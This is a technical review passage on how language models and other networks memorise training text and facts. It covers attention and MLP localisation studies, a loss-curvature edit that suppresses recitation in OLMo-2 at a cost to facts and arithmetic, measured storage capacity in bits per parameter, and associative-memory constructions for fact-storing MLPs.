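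The method of choosing weights also favours shared components. Each weight's score is a total over 64 passages, so a weight that helps slightly with all of them can outrank one that is essential to a single passage. MLP layers also have more weights, so their total signal can be large even if no single weight scores highly. Suppose 60% of the signal is spread evenly over a million MLP weights and 40% over a thousand attention weights. Removing the thousand highest-scoring weights would then affect only attention, although most of the signal is in the MLP layers.

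This explanation is plausible, but Eichin and colleagues did not test it by removing the MLP weights specific to each passage. Chang and colleagues provide some support for it. They found that switching off selected MLP units harmed recall of the target passage about four times as much as recall of other memorised text. Editing MLP weights can also suppress recitation, so attention is not the only place to intervene.

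### Other model families

Eichin and colleagues found no single attention head whose removal erased the memorised passages in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more. They tested removing individual weights only in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues extended the study of attention heads to models of up to 32 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and OLMo 1, 2 and 3 families. They replaced the output of one head at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and counted how many tokens of a memorised continuation changed.

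The first layers were generally important, but the pattern across the remaining layers depended on the model family. In Pythia-12B, the number of heads important for many kinds of text fell steadily with depth. OLMo2-13B also had such heads in its middle and later layers. Models of different sizes within a family had similar patterns, and StarCoder, trained only on code, differed most from the others. A result from one Pythia model may therefore hold for larger Pythia models but not for other families.

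Single heads also mattered less in larger models. Removing a head in layer 0 changed about 15% of the tokens in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 1 and about 5% in the seven-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues report that a few heads are important for nearly every kind of text, but their figures show none important for all kinds in Pythia-12B or the two larger StarCoder models. Similarly, researchers found no single decisive head in larger Pythia models.

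Chen and colleagues added noise to the residual stream at the first layer, without removing any MLP layers, and compared the MLP outputs with and without the noise. In later layers, the outputs partly recovered, but less so for memorised text. Recitation is therefore sensitive to early disturbances, but the experiment does not show where the text is stored.

### Guessing and recalling

The emphasis on lower layers may partly depend on which texts researchers count as memorised. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?* (2026), trained image-recognition networks to classify the attention patterns of Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. The clearest division was between continuations that a model could largely guess from the prefix, because they repeated the prefix or followed a template, and those it had to recall. Attention in the lower layers was most useful for identifying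 guessed text, while attention between neighbouring tokens in the highest layers was most useful for identifying recalled text.

Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' samples were code, whose strict syntax makes continuations easier to guess. This weakens the earlier evidence for lower layers. The objection is less convincing against Eichin and colleagues, who excluded code and repeating patterns and still found the strongest learning signals in the lower layers. The two studies also measured different things, and a pattern that helps a classifier recognise recalled text may not be needed to recall it. But Dentan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation while preserving general performance, so those layers probably contribute to recitation.

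Dentan and colleagues also doubt that recollection is a separate kind of memorisation, because their classifiers often confused it with the other kinds. Eichin and colleagues found a difference in how passages survive training, but the finished model could still recall passages that differ in this way by the same means. The number of copies may also be misleading. Eichin and colleagues counted exact copies of the 32-token continuation, but according to Dentan and colleagues, Huang, Yang and Potts showed in 2024 that most passages supposedly memorised from a few copies had near-copies in the data or followed a template.

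## Separating memorised from shared directions in MLP weights

Studies that search for memorised items in particular layers, attention heads or hidden units have found them in different places. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead sort the contents of MLP matrices by direction. A direction is a pattern of change across all the weights of a matrix, so a memorised item can have its own direction even if it shares every weight with other items. They rank the directions by loss curvature and delete those with the lowest curvature. The edited models reproduce far less memorised text and reason about as well as before, but they recall fewer facts and make more mistakes in arithmetic.

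### Curvature for one example and for many

Loss curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. If the curvature is c, a small move of length t away from a minimum raises the loss by about ½ct².

Earlier research linked memorisation with high curvature. A memorised answer depends on an exact match, so a small disturbance is enough to break it. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, by Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, proposed using the curvature around a training example to measure how far a network has memorised it, although it measured curvature by changing the input rather than the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that when image generators began to memorise, the training images they copied had higher curvature than those they did not.

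The relationship reverses when the curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose a model with two weight directions is trained on 1,000 examples. Every example uses the shared direction, but only one memorised example uses the private direction.

| | Curvature, shared direction | Curvature, private direction |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 999 ordinary examples | 1 | 0 |
| The memorised example | 1 | 100 |
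| Average over all 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

The memorised example's loss curves much more sharply along the private direction than along the shared one. A move of 0.1 along the private direction raises that example's loss by 0.5 but the average loss by only 0.0005. The same move along the shared direction would raise the average loss ten times as much. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts the private one near the bottom.

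This depends on different memorised examples relying on different directions. If 100 of the 1,000 examples were memorised and all relied on the same private direction, its average curvature would be 10, and it would rank above the shared one.

### Estimating curvature from activations and gradients

A full table of curvatures has one entry for every pair of weights. An MLP matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 has about 45 million weights, so its table would have about two quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues instead approximate the table with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

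Suppose the matrix W turns an incoming activation vector a into an output Wa, and let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the model's answer with respect to that output. The simplest kind of weight direction is uvᵀ, which reads how far the input points along v and writes that amount along u. Moving W in this direction changes the log-probability at the rate (u·g)(v·a). The average square of this rate is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions react to the move, and it serves as the curvature:

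curvature along uvᵀ = ⟨(u·g)² (v·a)²⟩

K-FAC replaces the average of the product with a product of averages:

curvature along uvᵀ ≈ ⟨(u·g)²⟩ × ⟨(v·a)²⟩ = (uᵀK_out u) × (vᵀK_in v)

Here K_in = ⟨aaᵀ⟩ is the covariance of the incoming activations (without subtracting their mean), and K_out = ⟨ggᵀ⟩ is the covariance of the outgoing gradients. A direction is therefore flat if the inputs rarely point along v, or if changes along u rarely affect the prediction. For the matrix above, the two covariance matrices together have about 138 million entries.

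To compute K_out, the method samples an answer from the model's own predictions and uses that answer's gradient, so it needs text but no labels. For the language models, Merullo and colleagues collected these statistics from about 20 million tokens of training text.

### The edit step by step

1. Find the eigenvectors of K_out and K_in, which are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … and v₁, v₂, …, with eigenvalues λᵢ and μⱼ that give the average squared gradient or activation along each one.
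2. Rotate the MLP matrix into these directions: C = U_outᵀ W U_in. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the strength with which W connects input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ.
3. Give each pair (i, j) the curvature λᵢμⱼ and rank the pairs from highest to lowest.
4. Keep pairs from the top of the list until they account for a set share of the total curvature, and set the other entries of C to zero.
5. Rotate back: W′ = U_out C′ U_inᵀ, where C′ is the reduced matrix.

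Take a small case with λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1). The four pairs have curvatures 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. With semicolons between rows, let

C = [2, 1; 1, 3]

With a threshold of 60%, the edit keeps only the first pair, since 12 is 60% of 20, and the result is C′ = [2, 0; 0, 0]. The edit deletes the largest entry, 3, because it belongs to the flattest pair. The edit selects connections by how much the model's predictions on typical text depend on them, regardless of their size.

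Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised text activates the flat directions more strongly. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, activations along the bottom half of the input directions were 23.1% stronger for memorised text than for other text. Along the top tenth, they were 26% stronger for other text.

### Recitation in OLMo-2

The main experiments used OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 training passages that the model recited, each with a 64-token prompt and a 48-token continuation. They used half of the passages to choose settings and the other half for testing. They also used 512 historical quotations only for testing, where the model had to produce the last eight tokens. The best settings kept 60% of the curvature in the two of the gated MLP's three matrices that read from the residual stream,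 in layers 23 to 25.

They compared the edit with two alternatives. The first, BalancedSubnet, comes from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024). It trains a mask that picks out a small set of weights to remove, favouring weights that the model needs to produce a given list of memorised sequences and penalising those it also needs for other text. In a four-layer language model trained on data with planted noisy sequences, removing the selected weights reduced the share of those sequences that the model reproduced from 13% to zero, while perplexity rose only from 56.9 to 57.2. The second alternative uses singular value decomposition to split a weight matrix into simple parts ordered by size, then deletes the smallest parts without using any data.

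| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit was much better than BalancedSubnet at suppressing quotations it had never been tuned on. But the quotations are shorter than the passages in the other test, and exact recitation of a long passage is easier to disrupt. If each token independently had a 94% chance of surviving an edit, a 48-token passage would survive intact about 5% of the time and an eight-token quotation about 61% of the time, which is close to the results for BalancedSubnet. By the same calculation, an edit that left 3.4% of the long passages intact would leave about 57% of the quotations intact. The curvature edit left only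 16.1%, so it must have damaged something that the quotations also depend on.

Only 8.8% of the edited model's continuations of training passages were still at least 75% similar to the original, so most failures were more than small slips. After BalancedSubnet, the model often answered memorised prompts by repeating the word "measure", whereas after the curvature edit it usually produced readable text. On ordinary text, though, BalancedSubnet changed the model's ranking of likely next tokens less than the other two methods did.

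The singular-value edit worked about as well as the curvature edit in this model, with slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest parts of a trained matrix may happen to line up with the main directions of its inputs, but they did not test this. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) reports that other studies disagree about what the small parts do. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit.

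Suppressing recitation does not by itself show where a model stores the text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* found that removing random attention heads from GPT-2 XL left fewer memorised sequences than removing carefully chosen heads (330 against 473), but random removal also raised perplexity from 10 to 147. Merullo and colleagues' edit raised perplexity by 20%, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the suppressed recitation, though still possible.

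The edit also may not erase the memorised text. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back. They counted only the model's most likely continuation. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a passage as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, including random samples, comes close to it. By that test, the paper's own edit of a few MLP output vectors left 24% of 634 passages recoverable in the original OLMo-7B.

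The statistics need no labels, but the researchers used labels to choose the layers, because they searched for settings that suppressed known memorised passages. The layers that worked best were in the upper part of the network, whereas Stoehr and colleagues' gradients in GPT-Neo 125M and Eichin and colleagues' learning signals in Pythia had both pointed to the lower layers. The research on editing facts showed that the layers where an edit works best need not be the ones that store the information.

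### Random labels in a vision transformer

Merullo and colleagues also trained vision transformers with 86 million parameters on ImageNet for 300 epochs, with random labels on 10% of the images. They knew the correct label for each memorised image, so they could test whether the edit restored it. They edited the MLPs in the first and last of the 12 layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

| Vision transformer | Random labels reproduced | True labels given for the same images | Accuracy on new images |
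|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Singular values | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

After the curvature edit, the network gave relabelled images their true labels almost as often as it classified new images correctly. The network still contained the information needed to recognise the relabelled images, but the deleted directions had been overriding it. Accuracy on new images also improved, though it remained below the 77.2% achieved by a network trained without random labels.

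The 2021 rewinding experiments also recovered lost accuracy by changing late weights. Here, however, editing the first layer helped too, and editing both ends of the network worked best. Networks trained with more weight decay usually separated memorised images from others more sharply along the curvature directions.

### Effects on facts and arithmetic

A direction can be flat because it stores one recited passage, or because it stores something useful for only a few texts. Deleting flat directions should therefore damage other abilities as well as recitation, and the benchmark scores for OLMo-2 7B confirm this.

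| Task | No edit | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| The same, with a source text in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Questions about particular people and things (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

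In the summary of results, scores were 95% to 106% of the original on logical tasks, 93% to 99% on questions with a source text, 74% to 86% on questions answered from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. BalancedSubnet suppressed recitation less broadly but did less damage to facts and arithmetic.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It hardly changed for the largest city of a country, a common kind of fact, but fell by 78% relative to the original for the chief executive of a company. The researchers ordered these relations only roughly by frequency, using data from an earlier OLMo model, but the pattern fits the explanation that a common fact's direction has a higher average curvature because many texts use it.

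The edited model does worse at mathematics at least partly because it makes arithmetic errors. In one word problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The model worked out all three numbers with exactly the same reasoning as before the edit, then added them to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of harder mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

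Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that little other text uses. Low curvature is consistent with both, because curvature measures how widely a direction matters, not what it does. Object counting, which also needs exact numbers, fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. BalancedSubnet also lowered counting, to 45.6%, but hardly affected multi-step arithmetic, so some of the damage to counting may have another cause.

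Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes the method as "not yet mature" because it can be heavy-handed and still miss some memorised examples.

### How this relates to the geometry of activations

K_in describes the shape of the cloud of all inputs to a layer. Its eigenvectors are the cloud's main directions, measured from the origin. If the edit deletes every pair that includes an input direction v, the weight matrix no longer responds to differences between inputs along v.

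This resembles the account of memorisation as a change in the shape of class manifolds, but it does not measure their radius or dimension. Those depend on which inputs belong to the same class, and K_in ignores classes. Regrouping relabelled images by their true labels can therefore change the radius and dimension without changing K_in. K_out does not use the assigned labels either, and it includes information about the rest of the network that activations alone do not contain. Flat weight directions are therefore not evidence that the manifolds of memorised classes have a small radius or low dimension.

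The vision transformers would allow a direct comparison because they have both classes and random labels. If the edit reverses the change that Stephenson and colleagues described, it should make clouds of images grouped by random label harder to separate and clouds grouped by true label easier to separate. Merullo and colleagues report accuracy and activation strength, which do not show whether this happens.

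### Tests and related methods in 2026

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) independently tested the main idea in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. Their results support it but show that it depends on the layer and the data. They used networks small enough to calculate the exact Fisher information within each layer, without K-FAC, and kept only the sharpest directions.

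They first added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-20. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed around 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together, so no choice of directions separated the two.

When 10% of the photographs had wrong labels, the separation in one late convolutional layer was clear if Bernstein and colleagues estimated curvature from only the correctly labelled images, and weaker if they included the mislabelled ones. For the whole network, the separation broke down when they included the mislabelled images. The method is therefore less useful when nobody knows which examples are correctly labelled.

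Averaging also does not fully explain the results for these photographs. If wrong labels occupied private directions, mislabelled images should have contributed more to the flat directions than to the sharp ones. The noise images fit this prediction, but mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion to all directions, from flat to sharp.

The evidence from transformers is more specific to MLPs. Bernstein and colleagues trained small three-block models to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The models first learned to infer new rules, then memorised the fixed set of rules in their training data. Keeping only the sharp directions of the second block's MLP made the models worse at memorised rules but better at new ones, recovering about half of the ability they had lost since their best point in training. The same operation on any other layer, including every attention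 layer, made them worse at both.

Bernstein and colleagues also worked out a linear model in which each example has r informative features and d "barcode" features, random numbers that identify the example but are unrelated to its label. Fitting n noisy labels with both kinds adds an error on new data of

V × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where V is the total variance of the label noise. With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 400, this is 0.68V, and deleting the barcode weights removes it. In practice, however, an edit has to identify these weights by their curvature. If an informative feature has a variance below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or 1.64 here, compared with 1 for each barcode feature, its direction mixes with the barcodes and the deletion removes part of it too. Something similar could explain why the edit of OLMo-2 damages rare facts, although the linear model is far simpler than a language model.

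Two other methods write new information into flat directions. *CrispEdit* (2026) ranks pairs of directions with K-FAC, as Merullo and colleagues do, but confines edits to the flat pairs to disturb the model's other abilities as little as possible. In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to fine-tuning and to removing selected knowledge. They report a better balance between new and old skills than with the methods they compared it to.

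These methods rely on flat directions mattering little to general ability. This is compatible with the loss of arithmetic and facts in OLMo-2, because curvature predicts the effect of small changes, and deleting all the flat directions at once is a large change. For a change ΔW confined to directions with curvature of at most κ, Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate limit of ½κ‖ΔW‖² on the change in the model's predictions, averaged over a chosen sample of text. An average over general text can also hide a serious loss on the few questions that need a rare fact or an exact sum.

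## How many facts an MLP can store

When Merullo and colleagues deleted the flat directions from OLMo-2's MLP layers, the model lost rare facts as well as memorised text. This makes sense if each fact needs its own share of the weights' capacity. A counting argument gives the minimum capacity a set of facts needs. Since 2024, researchers have designed MLPs whose size grows with the number of facts about as slowly as this minimum does.

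### The counting bound

Suppose a model has to store F facts, each linking one of F keys to one of F possible answers. Every key can have any of the F answers, so there are F^F possible sets of facts. A model with p parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bp) different settings, and each setting produces only one set of answers. A model that can store any set of facts therefore needs

2^(bp) ≥ F^F, which means bp ≥ F log₂ F

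For F = 1,000 facts, each fact takes log₂ F, or about 10 bits, so the model needs about 10,000 bits in total. If each parameter holds 2 bits, that takes at least 5,000 parameters. The bound applies to every architecture. It doesn't count the vectors that represent the keys and answers, which the rest of the network supplies.

Facts with fewer possible answers need fewer bits. If each of the 1,000 answers belongs to exactly one key, as with countries and their capitals, the total falls to about 8,500 bits. The 1,500 athletes in *Fact Finding* played only three sports, so storing each athlete's sport takes at most 1.6 bits, or about 2,400 bits in all.

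A model with too few bits has to leave some facts out. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove a lower bound on the loss of a model with B bits that chooses among M answers. The bound is log M times the combined frequency of all facts beyond the B/log₂ M most common ones. If M is about 1,000, each fact takes about 10 bits, so a model with 5,000 bits can store only about half of 1,000 equally common facts. In real text some facts are far more common than others, and a model with limited space does best to store the common ones.

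### Theorems about memorisation

In 1988 Eric Baum showed that a network with one hidden layer of about N/d threshold units can fit any labels on N inputs of d dimensions. Each unit has d input weights, so the network has roughly one weight per example. In 2020 Bubeck and colleagues studied how large a network with real-valued outputs has to be to memorise its data.

Later theorems show that far fewer parameters are enough. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer can memorise the next token for N sequences with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that the length of the sequences hardly affects this number. Labelling all n tokens of every sequence takes about √(nN) parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato conclude that attention can identify a sequence with few parameters, and that the feed-forward layers become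 the bottleneck when the model has to label each token.

The constructions that need only √N parameters are consistent with the counting bound, which grows at least in proportion to N, because each parameter needs about √N bits, as Nichani and colleagues point out. Memorising a million sequences would take roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each, or a million bits in total. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per parameter, and often fewer after training. The proof also uses a network with about √N layers and assumes that different input tokens are well separated. Without that separation, even a network with unlimited precision needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to memorise arbitrary points. The theorems therefore show what weights could do in principle, but they are a poor guide to what a trained model will store.

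### Measured bits per parameter

In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on synthetic facts and estimated that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained on random tokens instead and estimated about 3.6. Each of their training sequences had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. No general rule can predict random tokens, so a model can learn to predict them only by memorising them.

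Morris and colleagues measured memorisation as compression. A model that has stored nothing gives the right token a probability of 1/2,048, or 11 bits of uncertainty. If training raises the probability to one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored 10 bits. They added up the stored bits over all sequences and increased the number of sequences until the total stopped rising. Their models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%.

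If the same rate holds, a model with eight billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text takes up about seven terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much, so the model can memorise only a small part of that text.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used the same method on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. With all its weights trained, the same model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the result of Morris and colleagues for 32-bit weights.

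For larger models, the evidence is less direct because it comes from measurements of accuracy rather than of bits stored. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open-weight models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, on obscure facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² of 0.91). At a given size, newer models were not measurably more accurate, although they usually reason better. Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative MLPs per layer and use only a few for each token. In these models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use, as one would expect if the unused MLPs hold facts about other subjects. Li took the range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work.

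### Why the figures differ

Part of the variation comes from how long the models trained. When Tan and colleagues measured capacity after 16,000 training steps, most of the results were 14% to 34% lower than after 256,000 steps. Even at 256,000 steps, capacity was still growing by 2% to 7% with each doubling of training. All the measured capacities are lower limits, because models might store more with more training or a better training method.

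Capacity also depends on the type of layer. With about 37,000 trainable parameters, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B the difference was larger, at 2.27 against 0.53 bits per parameter, although these runs were short. A likely reason is that an MLP adapter changes the vector at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions. These results are some of the clearest evidence that MLP weights are better suited to storage, because random tokens have no linguistic structure that could favour one type of layer. However, the adapters were small additions to existing layers, and none of these studies measured the capacity of a whole model's MLP layers alone.

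The rest of the network can also limit how much is stored. An adapter on a network with random, fixed weights at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output scores were so small that no token could reach a probability above about 2%. After Tan and colleagues multiplied the scores by a single trainable number, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

Finally, the models in these studies memorised different things. Song and Ye, in their work on grokking, found only 0.785 bits per parameter when small transformers learned one random label for each short input, whereas Morris and colleagues trained their models to predict every token of a longer sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned facts, and probably used part of their capacity to store the form in which the facts appeared. Their estimate also relied on quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer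 bits. A capacity figure for a transformer therefore applies only to a particular kind of material and way of training.

Cover's limit for a flat boundary with N weights is about 2N points, or 2 bits per weight. Transformers store a similar amount per parameter, though most of their weights are many layers away from the output.

### Storing facts as a sum of pairs

The simplest way for an MLP to store facts is to give each one its own hidden unit, with the key as the input weights and the answer as the output weights. In a layer whose input and output have 512 dimensions, this takes 1,024 weights per fact. If there are 10,000 possible answers, a fact carries about 13.3 bits, so each weight holds 0.013 bits. Trained transformers store well over a hundred times as much per weight, so facts must share weights.

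An associative memory, an idea from the 1970s, lets them share. It stores pairs of keys and answers in a single matrix by adding up one product for each pair:

W = Σₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Here kₜ is the key vector of fact t and vₜ is its answer vector. Researchers call this a Hebbian memory, after Donald Hebb's proposal that a connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. For the key of fact i, the matrix returns

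Wkᵢ = (kᵢ·kᵢ)vᵢ + Σₜ≠ᵢ (kₜ·kᵢ)vₜ

The first term is the right answer, and the second is cross-talk from every other fact whose key overlaps with kᵢ. The model's prediction is the answer vector that has the largest dot product with the output.

Suppose two facts have keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and answers (1, 0) and (0, 1). The overlap between the keys is 0.6, so the memory returns (1, 0.6) for the first key. The right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0.6, which gives a decoding margin of 0.4. If the memory used the square of the overlap, it would return (1, 0.36) and the margin would be 0.64.

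Perpendicular keys would avoid cross-talk, but only d of them fit into d dimensions. Nichani and colleagues prove that random keys and answers allow many more facts. The overlap between two random vectors of length 1 is about 1/√d. Each unwanted fact changes a score by the product of two such overlaps, one between keys and one between answers, which is about 1/d. The signs of these changes are random, so F unwanted facts together change the score by about (√F)/d. This stays small while F is well below d², so the number of facts can grow almost in proportion to the matrix's d² weights.

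An MLP can go further because its nonlinearity can raise the overlaps to a higher power, as in the example. Nichani and colleagues choose the first layer at random and set the second so that the output is approximately

MLP(x) ≈ Σₜ (kₜ·x)^q vₜ

An overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001 at q = 3, while a perfect match stays at 1. With m hidden units, this MLP can store close to md facts, again in proportion to its number of weights. In MLPs trained on the same problem by gradient descent, the number of stored facts grew as the theorem predicts.

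The guarantee is very loose. It requires the number of parameters to exceed F by a factor of (log F)¹², whereas the counting bound requires a single log F. For 10,000 facts, the extra factor is about 40 billion. In practice the construction needs far fewer parameters, but the proof does not explain how real MLPs store facts so efficiently.

Nichani and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. They prove that it can store the facts either in its attention weights or in its MLP. In experiments with 32 subjects and 32 relations, models could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention weights, provided attention was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. This trade-off could help explain why factual recall depends mainly on MLP layers in GPT-type models but more on attention in Qwen.

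A simplified version of this transformer went through a stage in training where it used only the relation. If asked for the capital of France at this stage, it would give a random capital. It later learned to use the subject too.

### Decodability

The theorems of Nichani and colleagues assume that keys and answers point in random directions. Real embeddings tend to crowd together in some directions, which makes the answers harder to tell apart. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, measure this difficulty with a quantity they call decodability:

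ρ = max over all outputs uᵢ of [ min over i ≠ j of (vᵢ − vⱼ)·uᵢ / (‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ ‖uᵢ‖) ]

Each uᵢ is the output the MLP should produce to select answer i. The fraction is the cosine between this output and the direction that separates answer i from answer j. Decodability is the smallest such cosine over all pairs, when the outputs are chosen to make that smallest value as large as possible.

An output equal to the correct answer's vector can still select the wrong answer. Suppose the only two answers are (1, 0) and (2, 0). The output (1, 0) scores 1 for the first answer and 2 for the second, so it selects the second. The output (−1, 0) scores −1 for the first and −2 for the second, so it selects the first.

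For four answers spaced evenly around a circle, ρ is 0.71. For eight, it is 0.38. The number of parameters in the construction of Dugan and colleagues grows as

ρ⁻² × F log F

so moving from four answers to eight raises the first factor from 2 to about 6.8. If ρ stays above some fixed value as F grows, the construction matches the growth rate of the counting bound.

It works in two steps:

1. An encoder turns each key into a short code for its answer. For each number in the code, it uses about 2F parameters to give all F keys their exact values.
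2. A linear decoder expands the code into an output vector that selects the right answer.

The code can be short because the decoder only has to give the right answer the highest score, not reproduce the answer vector exactly. A random projection to about ρ⁻² log F dimensions preserves the angles between the vectors well enough for this. Merging the decoder with the encoder's output matrix then gives an ordinary gated MLP.

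In experiments with a fixed number of facts, decodability predicted the size of MLP needed with an R² above 0.97, both for this construction and for MLPs trained by gradient descent. The largest cosine between any two answer vectors, a more familiar measure, had an R² of only 0.44 for constructed MLPs and 0.10 for trained ones. The result for trained MLPs is more important because it suggests that they are subject to the same geometric limit. But Dugan and colleagues varied the answers only by stretching random vectors along some directions and squeezing them along others, so the fit may not be as close for the embeddings of a language model.

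Trained MLPs needed about a twentieth of the parameters of the constructed ones. When gradient descent also chose the encoder and decoder, the gap narrowed to about a factor of four. The two-step design is therefore a plausible model of how storage grows with size, but trained MLPs must be storing facts more efficiently.

### Signal and cross-talk in a gated MLP

Garcia and colleagues return to the idea of a sum of stored pairs and show that every MLP can take this form. Write the MLP as Bφ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of hidden activations. Take F inputs xₜ with outputs yₜ, and let S be the average of φ(xₜ)φ(xₜ)ᵀ. Since each yₜ is Bφ(xₜ),

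(1/F) Σₜ yₜ φ(xₜ)ᵀ = BS

Multiplying both sides by S⁻¹φ(z) gives

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σₜ yₜ K(xₜ, z), with K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀS⁻¹φ(z)

The output for a new input z is a sum of the stored outputs, each weighted by how similar z is to the corresponding stored input. The function K, called a kernel, measures this similarity.

The equation holds for any set of inputs for which S has an inverse, even if the MLP's weights are random, so it cannot show which facts a trained MLP has stored. It is useful for design, because it reduces building a good fact-storing MLP to choosing a good kernel.

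Garcia and colleagues choose a gated MLP without a nonlinear function on the gate:

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

The matrices A and G are random, and B is the sum of the products vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ over all facts. On average, the resulting kernel is the squared overlap (k·x)², as in the small example above.

The margin of fact i over a wrong answer j is the difference between their scores. It splits into two parts:

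margin = K(kᵢ, kᵢ) (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vᵢ + Σₜ≠ᵢ K(kₜ, kᵢ) (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vₜ

The first part is the signal. For random vectors of length 1 it is close to 1, because K(kᵢ, kᵢ) is about 1 and the answers are nearly perpendicular. The second part is the cross-talk. With m hidden units, and m well below d², the similarity between two different keys is typically about 1/√m. The overlap (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vₜ is about 1/√d, leaving aside constant factors. Adding F such products with random signs gives about √(F/(md)). The smallest margin depends on the unluckiest of roughly F² pairs of right and wrong answers, which adds a factor of √(log F):

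smallest margin ≥ 1 − C√(F log F / (md))

Here C is a constant. Garcia and colleagues show that, for random keys and answers, no other kernel with m features can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

For 10,000 facts, 512 dimensions and C = 1, F log F is about 92,100 using natural logarithms. For the cross-talk term to be 0.5, md must be four times this number, or about 368,000, so m is about 720. The three matrices together then have about 1.1 million weights. A quarter of that width, about 180 hidden units, would be enough to make the margin barely positive.

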